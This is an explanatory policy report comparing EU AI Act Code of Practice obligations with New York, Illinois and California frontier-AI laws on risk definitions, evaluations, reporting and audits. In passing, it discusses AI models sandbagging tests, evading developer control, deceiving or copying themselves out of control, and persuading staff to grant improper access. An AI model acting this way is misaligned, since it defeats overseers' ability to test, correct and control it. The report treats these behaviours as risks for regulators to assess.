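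Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so a harm that much weaker models could cause just as easily doesn't qualify. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or the harm they could do. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, which runs from the provider to the companies that build products on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage.

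The states' definition is narrower and more precise. In both the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a catastrophic risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material, and it comes from a frontier developer's work on a frontier model, including storing the model or using it internally.
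- That work would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to property damage or loss above $1 billion.
- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon; carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

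California uses the same test. According to CSIS, earlier bills required at least 100 deaths, but the final text of SB 53 lowered the figure to 50, which the other states then adopted.

The single-incident condition excludes losses spread across unconnected incidents. If fraudsters used a model in 2,000 unconnected scams that each cost victims $1 million, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. EU law has no such condition, so a provider may have to assess a harm that builds up slowly across millions of conversations.

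The states also exclude three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore doesn't have to treat a fact from a chemistry textbook as a catastrophic risk, but it can't excuse a dangerous answer because a competitor's chatbot gives the same one. The exclusion covers only information, so it probably doesn't extend to help that a user couldn't look up, such as working out why a particular experiment failed.

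Lawful activity of the federal government is also excluded, so a developer need not count the risk from, for example, a lawful military operation that uses its model. The last exclusion is for harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, if a hospital's systems fail while a frontier model is drafting its letters, the developer need not assess that risk. This exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

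### Where the lists of risks overlap

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code, names four risks that every signatory must assess. Three of them have counterparts in state law.

| Risk | The Code | State laws (only above the casualty or damage threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Making attacks or accidents easier or more severe, at any stage from design to use | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon |
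| Loss of control | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by human attackers | A cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Not covered |
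| Autonomous crime | Not named separately | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by the model without meaningful human oversight |
| Other harms to society | The provider must look for them and assess any that are systemic | Not covered |

The state laws and the Code overlap less on cyberattacks than they appear to. If a criminal gang uses a model to find weaknesses in a power grid and directs it at each step, humans are overseeing the attack and the model is under its user's control, so the attack seems to fall outside the states' definition however much damage it does. Under the Code, the same attack is a standard example of cyber offence, because the model has made it easier for malicious actors to mount a sophisticated attack. A hacker who gives an AI agent a target and leaves it to work alone is a harder case under the state laws, which do not define "meaningful" oversight.

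The Code doesn't name autonomous extortion or theft, but a provider may still have to assess them. METR's comparison lists only the four risks the Code names, while the Code also requires signatories to look for others. They must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples that include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. They then examine each candidate and keep those that meet the legal definition of systemic risk. An agent that could extort money from thousands of companies at once would be a plausible candidate under public security, so a provider could reuse much of the work it had done for California.

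Manipulation and other harms to society are the clearest examples of risks that the EU rules cover and the state laws don't. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people can't reasonably detect the influence. A model could change the result of an election this way without injuring anyone or damaging property, so the states' definition wouldn't cover it.

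### The Code's assessment cycle

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. It first identifies the systemic risks, which always include the four named ones, and then writes scenarios of how each harm could happen. For cyber offence, one scenario might be a small criminal group using the model to break into a hospital network.

To analyse each risk, the company then gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as past incidents, expert interviews and forecasts. It also evaluates the model itself, including through open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It works out the steps by which the model could lead to harm, and estimates how probable and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". After release, the company has to keep collecting evidence from users, incident reports and other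 sources.

Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For example, a company might define three tiers for cyber offence: finding known flaws in small programs, finding new flaws with an expert's guidance, and attacking well-defended networks without human help. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

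The company must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities, users may find ways around its safeguards, and later improvements may make the model more capable. If a model tests just below a dangerous tier, the company may therefore have to treat it as if it had already reached that tier.

Under the Code, a company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take whatever measures are needed, such as delaying the release, restricting access, adding safeguards or withdrawing a model already on sale. It then identifies and analyses the risks again and decides whether they are acceptable.

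A company must also repeat the assessment if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. This could happen after a serious incident, further training, access to new tools or the discovery of a better test. It must normally update the assessment for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, for example each time training compute doubles.

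The main weakness of this cycle is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. The Code requires the company to justify its tiers, but it sets no common limit, such as a maximum probability of a mass-casualty attack. Two companies could get similar test results for equally dangerous models and make opposite decisions. The AI Office can question a poor justification, so the Code's strictness will depend heavily on how readily it does.

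### What counts as a good evaluation?

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do or how it affects people. The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is accurate in the test setting), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere) and reproducibility (others can get consistent results with the same method).

Sample size is part of internal validity. Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 14% would still fail all 20 about 5% of the time, because 0.86^20 ≈ 0.05. Twenty failures are therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

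The Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means drawing out the most that a model can do. Testers must at least match the skill and resources of the people who might misuse the model in the scenarios under study. If a model succeeds on one attempt in five, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). An evaluation that allowed one attempt per task would therefore badly understate the danger from an attacker who can keep trying and recognise a success. Testers must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse because it is being tested.

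If the company relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable, it must test them too, including against people who try to break them. Testers often start with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which developers have not trained to refuse dangerous requests, to see what someone could do without the safeguards. They then attack the protected version to find out how hard the safeguards are to remove.

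The Code sets the following standards for the teams that carry out the evaluations and the resources they get:

- Expertise: the team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method or three years of relevant work is an indication of this.
- Access: where appropriate, the team can examine the model's internal activity, its raw outputs and its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). It can also use the version with the fewest safeguards.
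- Information: the team receives relevant training data, earlier test results and the instructions that the company gives the model.
- Time: at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Staff and compute: the team has enough people, engineering support and computing power to run long tests, repeat them and fix faults that could make the model look weaker than it is.

These standards apply to both internal teams and outside evaluators. The 20 days are a benchmark, and a company might justify a shorter period for repeating an established test. Four weeks is still a substantial commitment for a company hurrying to release a model, especially if it keeps training the model during that time and must check whether the results still hold. The Code is less specific about access. It does not state which tests need access to a model's internal activity, so companies and evaluators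 can reasonably disagree about what is "adequate".

### Can a developer pass with weak tests?

State law has no comparable testing standard. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" various subjects, including national and international standards and industry best practices. The Illinois list also covers:

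- the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities;
- the safeguards it applies in response to its assessments;
- its review of both before it deploys a model;
- its use of third parties.

METR finds that New York requires a more detailed framework than California does.

Under the state laws, a developer must follow its framework and, when it releases a model, summarise its assessments and their results. METR infers from this that the assessments are compulsory, although the laws do not specify which tests to run or how well to run them. The laws set no level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model. But if a developer promises in its framework not to release a model above some threshold, that promise is legally binding.

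Suppose a developer's only test for biological risk is a 20-question multiple-choice quiz that two employees wrote in an afternoon. The developer describes the quiz accurately in its framework and treats a perfect score as the sign of a dangerous model. The model gets 17 questions right, and the developer publishes the result and releases the model.

The developer has probably met its state duties on testing. The attorney general could argue that such a simple quiz can't identify a catastrophic risk and so isn't a real threshold. That argument has some basis, because the thresholds must serve to identify such risks, but the statutes let the developer define them. A court may be reluctant to invent a scientific standard that the legislature left out.

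The developer would be in more trouble for overstating what the quiz showed than for using such a weak test. State law forbids all frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An announcement that "rigorous testing found no biological risk" could well break this rule. The law makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but a developer that knew how weak its test was would struggle to rely on it.

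Publication puts some pressure on developers to improve their testing, since customers, researchers and journalists can compare tests across companies. But because a framework is binding, a company that promises more also takes on more legal risk. A cautious lawyer might advise it to promise only the tests it is certain to finish on time and to run any others voluntarily.

The same quiz would not satisfy EU law even if the developer had not signed the Code, because Article 55 itself requires state-of-the-art evaluation. The Code defines best practice as what providers of such models accept as best, and "state of the art" as going beyond that. A signatory therefore can't justify a poor test just by showing that its competitors use it. It may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

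EU terms such as "appropriate" and "adequate" are also open to argument, but the AI Office can tell a provider that its tests are not good enough. A state attorney general mainly has to show that the developer departed from its framework or misled the public. The EU standard also rises as testing methods improve, while the state requirement rises only when a developer revises its framework or a legislature changes the law.

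### Independent evaluators

The Code requires both the company's own team and independent external evaluators to test a model. METR reads this as requiring an external evaluation of each new frontier model, and then at least every six months for a company's most capable ones. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. They also need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security.

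There are two exceptions. The first lets a company skip external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the Code's publication. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and must not create any materially different risk scenario. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship that outperforms its predecessors normally won't.

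A company can also go ahead without external evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones and found none. The Code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days, separate from the 20 days recommended for testing. The company must treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company must also allow independent evaluation after release, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". It must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and it can't normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

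On third-party evaluation, California and New York require only disclosure. In a summary of California's SB 53, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" among the subjects of a large developer's transparency report. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. Illinois has the same disclosure rule and also requires an annual audit of whether a developer has followed the state's Act. The auditor does not have to test any models, although CSIS treats Illinois as requiring third-party evaluation.

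California dropped a similar requirement. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent auditors to check each year whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. They might have revealed that a developer had skipped a promised test, but not that the test itself was bad. CSIS reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act also included a third-party obligation, which legislators removed after fierce opposition.

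#### The dispute over compulsory evaluation

The same dispute took place in Europe over whether to require outside assessment before release. The think tank interface, which supports the requirement, called it arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting of the Code. Companies objected that it went beyond the AI Act. Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, countered that companies should not "grade their own homework".

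The companies' legal argument is reasonable, because Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't require an outsider to do it. CSIS also reads the Act as allowing internal or external evaluation. However, the Code is voluntary, and companies can agree to do more than the statute requires. The argument is more useful to a non-signatory such as Meta, which could try to show that a strong internal evaluation is enough to meet Article 55. It would have to persuade the Commission that its internal team was rigorous and independent enough.

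Bengio's argument is stronger. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a financial interest in finding it safe, and its employees may share assumptions that lead them to miss the same problems. Outside evaluators know the model less well and depend on the company for access. But their evaluation adds to the internal one, so these weaknesses are a reason to give them more time and information rather than leave them out.

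A shortage of qualified evaluators is probably the best practical objection. The chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and a small group of specialist organisations might be able to serve that many. If many more models cross the compute threshold, companies may more often have to rely on the exception for those that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. Public bodies could provide some of the capacity. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to pre-release testing by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such a body could perhaps count as an independent external evaluator under the Code, but it would need to cover all the relevant risks, including manipulation.

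### Models used only inside the company

A company can do harm with a model it never releases. For example, it might have the model write its security software or run experiments to build a more capable successor. If the model behaved deceptively or copied itself outside the company's control, it could affect people elsewhere even though no customer had ever used it.

The state laws cover risks from a developer's internal use of its own models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that a large developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from such use. In Illinois, this includes the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight, and the developer must explain how it reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively internally". Large developers also send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months.

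Amendments to SB 53 made those summaries confidential and removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model to third parties. Giving a model to an outside evaluator mainly for testing does not count as deployment, so a developer can have an unreleased model evaluated without first publishing a report on it.

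In the EU, it is less clear whether the duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The European Commission's guidelines cover internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, supports a broader reading for models with systemic risk. It relies on Recital 97 of the AI Act, which exempts other internal uses. The exemption does not apply if the provider has built a model with systemic risk into its own AI system and put that system into service. On this reading, even minor internal use of such a model could trigger the full EU duties.

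The opposing argument starts from the Act's binding definitions, which require a model to be available on the EU market and exclude earlier research and prototyping. A recital can help a court interpret these definitions but can't override them. A company has a strong case that it has made nothing available in the EU if it uses a model only for research in California, but a much weaker one if it has built the model into a system its European staff use every day.

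If a signatory intends to release a model in the EU, the Code requires it to manage risk throughout the model's life, including during development, and to stop developing or using the model if it finds the risks unacceptable. But the full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market. Until then, unless the results suggest that more is needed, the company can rely on lighter tests, such as automated ones, that do not have to meet the Code's detailed evaluation standards. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before any external evaluator sees it. During that time, Californian officials may get more regular information from the quarterly summaries than the AI Office has.

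### A worked example

Suppose that in spring 2028, when all four laws apply in full, a company with $2 billion in annual revenue is preparing to release a flagship model. It trained the model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, has signed the Code and plans to sell access in the EU and the United States. Its tests produce two worrying results.

In the first test, novices attempt a laboratory procedure that uses a harmless substitute for a dangerous pathogen. Those with internet access alone complete 15% of the steps, while those who also have the model complete 40%. In the second test, the company's researchers secretly instruct the model to favour one candidate in an election. After chatting with it about everyday subjects, participants are on average six percentage points more likely to support that candidate, and few notice the influence.

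#### The biological finding

In the EU, the company has to compare the biological result with the tiers in its Safety and Security Framework. It must test what the helpful-only version can do and whether attackers can defeat the model's safeguards, and have independent evaluators examine the risk. If the filters reliably block dangerous requests and the remaining risk is acceptable with a safety margin, the company may release the model. If evaluators can bypass the filters in an afternoon, the company will probably have to delay the release or limit access to vetted users, then assess the risk again.

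Under state law, the company must apply its own framework. If the framework sets the threshold at doubling novices' success, the model has crossed it, and the company must apply the safeguards it promised. If the threshold is instead completing the whole procedure, the model is below it, and the framework might not require any new safeguards. Either way, the company must summarise the assessment and its result in the transparency report, and it could not truthfully claim that the model gives novices no meaningful help.

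The exclusion for public information is unlikely to help the company much. The control group had internet access, so the difference of 25 percentage points suggests that the model gave participants something they could not easily find online. The company could still argue that the help fell short of "expert-level assistance", but its case would depend on what the novices had learned from the model.

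#### The persuasion finding

Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four named risks, so the company must follow the same process for the second result. It needs a measurable tier for persuasion and a realistic scenario, such as a political group running thousands of automated accounts. The company might train the model to refuse instructions to secretly influence voters, and it might also monitor for coordinated use. It must then test whether these measures work, and it must withhold the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

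The state laws do not require the company to act on the persuasion result as such. Changing votes does not in itself kill or injure people or damage property, and covert political persuasion is not on the states' list of dangerous conduct. The company can leave the result out of its frontier AI framework and transparency report, though it must document the result in detail for the AI Office.

The underlying ability may still matter under the state laws. A model that can influence voters without their noticing might also be able to trick a bank's employees into transferring money, and theft by false pretence is on the list if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The model might also persuade the company's own staff to give it access they should refuse, which could help it evade their control. If either possibility created a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident above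 the casualty or damage threshold, the company would have to deal with it as a catastrophic risk.

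## What must developers publish, file and have audited?

The state laws require a large frontier developer to publish its main safety documents on its website. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company instead sends the equivalent documents to the AI Office and may have to publish only summaries. Both use one document to describe how the company manages risk in general and another to report on each model.

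| Document | Main contents | Deadline | Updates | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (states) | How a large developer manages catastrophic risk, under ten topics | Already due in California; 1 January 2027 in New York; 1 January 2028 in Illinois | Yearly review; material changes go online within 30 days, with a justification | The public |
| Safety and Security Framework (Code) | How the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, decides what is acceptable and divides responsibility | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before its release | Yearly review, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework | AI Office; the public gets a summary if necessary |
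| Transparency report (states) | Basic facts about the model; from large developers, also summaries of risk assessments | By the time of deployment | New report for a substantially modified model | The public |
| Model Report (Code) | The model, its risks and safeguards, and the case for releasing it | Before release in the EU | When the case for the model's safety changes, and normally every six months for the most capable models | AI Office; the public gets a summary if necessary |

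### The frameworks

According to the New York State Senate's text of the March 2026 amendment, a large frontier developer must describe "in detail" how it handles ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
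4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively internally;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders or outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
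9. governing itself so that staff actually carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The California and Illinois laws cover the same ten topics, but they only require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. On protecting weights, for example, a developer in California might only need to write that it restricts access to unreleased weights and monitors for unauthorised transfers. In New York, it would probably have to explain who can approve access, how it would notice an attempted transfer and what it would do next, although it could redact anything that would help an intruder.

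The New York law does not define "in detail". DIGIT could do so by regulation. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that California's agency lacks this power. Even without a regulation, the attorney general can enforce the phrase, because New York penalises a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and a framework made up of generalities may not comply. Most large developers will presumably publish a single framework for all three states, so New York's wording is likely to set the level of detail in all of them.

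In all three states, a developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No regulator has to approve the change or the justification.

The statutes don't settle whether a developer can rely on a change to its framework before publishing it, within the 30 days allowed. Suppose a developer raises its threshold for dangerous biological capability on 1 March, releases a model on 10 March that would have failed the old threshold, and publishes the change on 30 March. It has met the publication deadline, but the attorney general could still argue that the published version remained binding until the developer replaced it, and that the release therefore broke the framework. A cautious developer would publish the change before relying on it.

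The Code's framework covers many of the same topics. According to METR, it mainly describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and how it divides responsibility internally. A signatory must also justify its criteria for acceptable risk and estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. State frameworks don't have to include this forecast.

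The signatory gives the AI Office access to the framework within five business days of adopting or updating it. Each update comes with a log of what changed and why. The AI Office therefore learns the reasons for a change sooner than the 30 days the states allow, but the public may never learn them.

### Reports on individual models

When a frontier developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, its transparency report has to give:

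- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

Most of this information would appear in an ordinary product announcement. The summaries that large developers must add are more useful. They cover the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of third-party evaluators and the other steps taken to follow its framework. A developer can put everything in a system card or model card, which many companies already publish to describe a new model's abilities and tests.

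The state laws do not define a substantial modification, so a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer might count further training that improves the model's performance in biology, but not a change to the tone of its answers. For a company that updates its models every few weeks, this choice will largely determine how often it has to report.

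A report written for California may need some changes for Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can check claims about models more easily. It does not name a format. The text also does not postpone transparency reports to 2028, so the duty appears to start on 1 January 2027. Large developers would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require until a year later. A developer with a California framework can use the assessments it made under that one.

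The Code's Model Report is more detailed than a state transparency report and is meant for a different reader. METR describes it as covering the model's architecture, capabilities and intended operation; the whole process of identifying, analysing and reducing risks; the role of external evaluators; and the safeguards. Above all, the company must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable. In a state transparency report, a developer only has to summarise what it assessed and found.

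The company normally submits the Model Report before placing the model on the EU market. The Code allows it to submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it has already sent an interim report explaining its reasons for going ahead and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

The two kinds of report also have different rules for updates. If researchers discovered six months after a release that a model was much better at designing pathogens than the company's tests suggested, the company would have to update its Model Report. No state law would require it to amend the transparency report unless it had also substantially modified the model, although repeating the old conclusions after the discovery could count as a misleading statement.

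#### Who gets to read them?

Under the Code, a signatory must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The signatory makes that judgement first, though the AI Office could challenge it. The signatory may also leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published.

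Publication lets researchers, customers and competitors look for weaknesses that a small government office might miss. But companies have good reason to keep public documents brief, because rivals will read them too. The AI Office can expect a more candid account in an unpublished filing, but outsiders then have to trust the office to read it critically.

This matters less for the largest models, because a company that sells the same model in Europe and the United States has to publish the state documents anyway, and Europeans can read them. But a model whose training compute falls between the EU and state thresholds, such as 5 × 10^25 FLOP, needs a Model Report in the EU and no transparency report in any of the three states. If its provider decides that a public summary is unnecessary, the public may see no account of its risks.

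### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the agency that administers each state law a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and are not made public. The Code has no equivalent quarterly filing.

In New York, a developer needs DIGIT's agreement to file on a different schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to consider negotiating one that requires fewer summaries. Summaries filed when new models are completed might be more useful than quarterly ones, since a developer that has changed little since its last filing would have little to add. But this schedule could leave officials uninformed for long periods while a company makes heavy use of an unreleased model.

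A developer must send a summary of "any assessment", so one that made no assessment in a given quarter could argue that it has nothing to send. The developer's framework partly closes this possible loophole, because it must explain how the developer assesses risk from internal use, and the developer must follow it. But a framework that promises assessments "as appropriate", rather than every month, might still leave some quarters with nothing to summarise.

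New York and Illinois must both restrict access to the summaries within government, but DIGIT may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The office responsible for suing a developer may therefore read what the developer submits in confidence.

### Registration and fees

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. California has no such requirement.

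The statement is about the company and does not describe its models' risks. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out the contents, and Illinois has copied them almost word for word:

- every name under which the developer does business;
- the addresses of its headquarters and of each office in the state;
- its significant owners;
- a main contact for official inquiries and two substitutes.

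The ownership rule is much stricter for private companies. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more, so a developer that goes public might no longer have to name any of its investors.

Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. In both states, they must also renew it when the information materially changes or the model's ownership changes.

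Large developers also pay "pro rata" shares of the cost of administering both laws, but the statutes do not specify the basis for dividing it. If running New York's office cost $6 million and six developers registered, an equal split would be $1 million each, while a split by revenue would charge most of the cost to the largest companies. In Illinois, developers pay a share of the estimated cost for the current year plus any shortfall from earlier years, and the fees are normally nonrefundable.

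Governor Hochul announced in September that New York would begin directing developers to register in November, according to a local news report, *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the state's registration portal opened on 10 November and that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must use it. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) cites the Department of Financial Services for the opening and gives the same deadline of 1 January 2027.

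The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, although Chip Dispatch's headline links the portal to fines of $1 million. A developer that registered 60 days late would face $60,000, plus any fees it owed. The attorney general might also argue that a missing statement is a failure to submit a required document, for which the higher maximum applies. Illinois has the same daily penalty.

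Illinois, like New York, will publish a list of the developers that have filed disclosure statements, without their contact details. The closest EU equivalent is the notice a provider sends the Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold. That notice covers a model, while a state disclosure statement covers the whole company and would not show how many frontier models it has.

### Illinois's annual audit

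From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the Illinois Act. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the duty begins.

#### Who may audit, and what do they check?

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards, a term from financial auditing that the Act does not adapt to AI. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors.

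In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first. Accounting and compliance firms may know little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. The firm suggests that cybersecurity auditors could acquire the missing expertise before 2028. An organisation that had helped write a developer's framework or test its models would already have the expertise, but it might end up auditing its own work and would have to disclose any conflict of interest in its report.

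Under the Illinois Act, the auditor checks compliance with one section, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries, redactions and the ban on misleading statements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* introduces the audit as a safety audit of frontier models, which makes it sound broader than it is. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in another section, so the auditor would examine it only indirectly, by checking whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its own framework.

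METR calls this a procedural audit, because the Act does not direct the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. If a developer promises in its framework to run three biological tests before each release, the auditor can check that staff ran all three, that someone reviewed the results before the release and that the transparency report summarised them accurately. The auditor does not have to run a fourth test or decide whether three were enough.

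The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may impose strict security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises or forbidding notes and copies.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The report must describe the audit's methods, identify the people who carried it out and disclose any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

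Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

The auditor has a clearer right to the full facts than the state does. If the agency or the attorney general requests the report, the Act entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions. But the Act also exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public-records requests, so its drafters must have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

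#### Is a procedural audit worth having?

Supporters want someone other than the developer to check its claims. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Act, presented it as a way to set clear expectations for "transparency, accountability and public safety". According to the website anintent, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, has objected, as Bengio did in Europe, to companies checking their own work.

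Without an audit, enforcement of a framework depends heavily on someone noticing a breach. Outsiders can read a developer's promise to run a test, but they can't see the laboratory records that would show whether it did. A whistleblower could report a skipped test, but would take a personal risk. A developer that knows an auditor will check every year, even if nobody complains, is less likely to skip a test to meet a release date.

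However, an audit of this kind may certify little more than paperwork. A developer whose only biological test is an easy multiple-choice quiz could pass if it gave the quiz on schedule and described it honestly. Customers might then take a clean report as evidence that the model is safe. The audit could also give developers another reason to promise little in their frameworks.

This objection is right about what the audit can prove, but it supports adding independent tests of models more than it supports dropping the audit. Investors want financial audits because they make accounts more reliable, even though they don't show that a company is well run. The Illinois audit could likewise make transparency reports more reliable. How much it achieves will depend on how specific the frameworks are, and New York's requirement for detail should help. An auditor can check a promise to run a named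 test at a given stage of training, but can do very little with a promise to "evaluate models rigorously".

### Redaction, confidentiality and retention

The states allow developers to redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they have removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

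A developer can redact without permission, so it decides first what counts as a trade secret. For example, it could black out the score at which it considers a model dangerous, arguing that competitors would learn from it. Readers would see the redaction and a short justification, but they could not judge whether the justification was true. The attorney general could contest the redaction as unnecessary, and under the five-year rule the original should still exist if that happens.

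The AI Office normally receives the Code's framework and Model Reports unredacted, and the AI Act requires the authorities to keep the information they obtain, including trade secrets, confidential. A company has to decide what to remove from a published summary, but it can't cite commercial secrecy to withhold the same facts from the regulator.

Public-records laws let anyone ask to see government papers, so documents that developers file privately with the states need an exemption. New York exempts critical safety incident reports and assessments of the risks of using models internally. The drafting is slightly careless, because the exemption refers to assessments under section 1421, while the duty to file summaries of them is in section 1422. A court would probably find that the exemption covers the summaries too, since section 1421 requires the framework to describe those assessments.

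Illinois exempts the same two kinds of document, along with unredacted audit reports and the auditor's working papers. Neither state's AI law specifically exempts disclosure statements, so whether a journalist could obtain a private developer's list of owners would depend on the general exceptions in each state's public-records law.

New York's exemption continues to apply when DIGIT passes a report to another government body, but New York can't control the public-records laws of other states or the federal government. Sharing may become more common. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This could spare officials in several states from analysing the same risks separately, but the information could also leak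 from each additional recipient.

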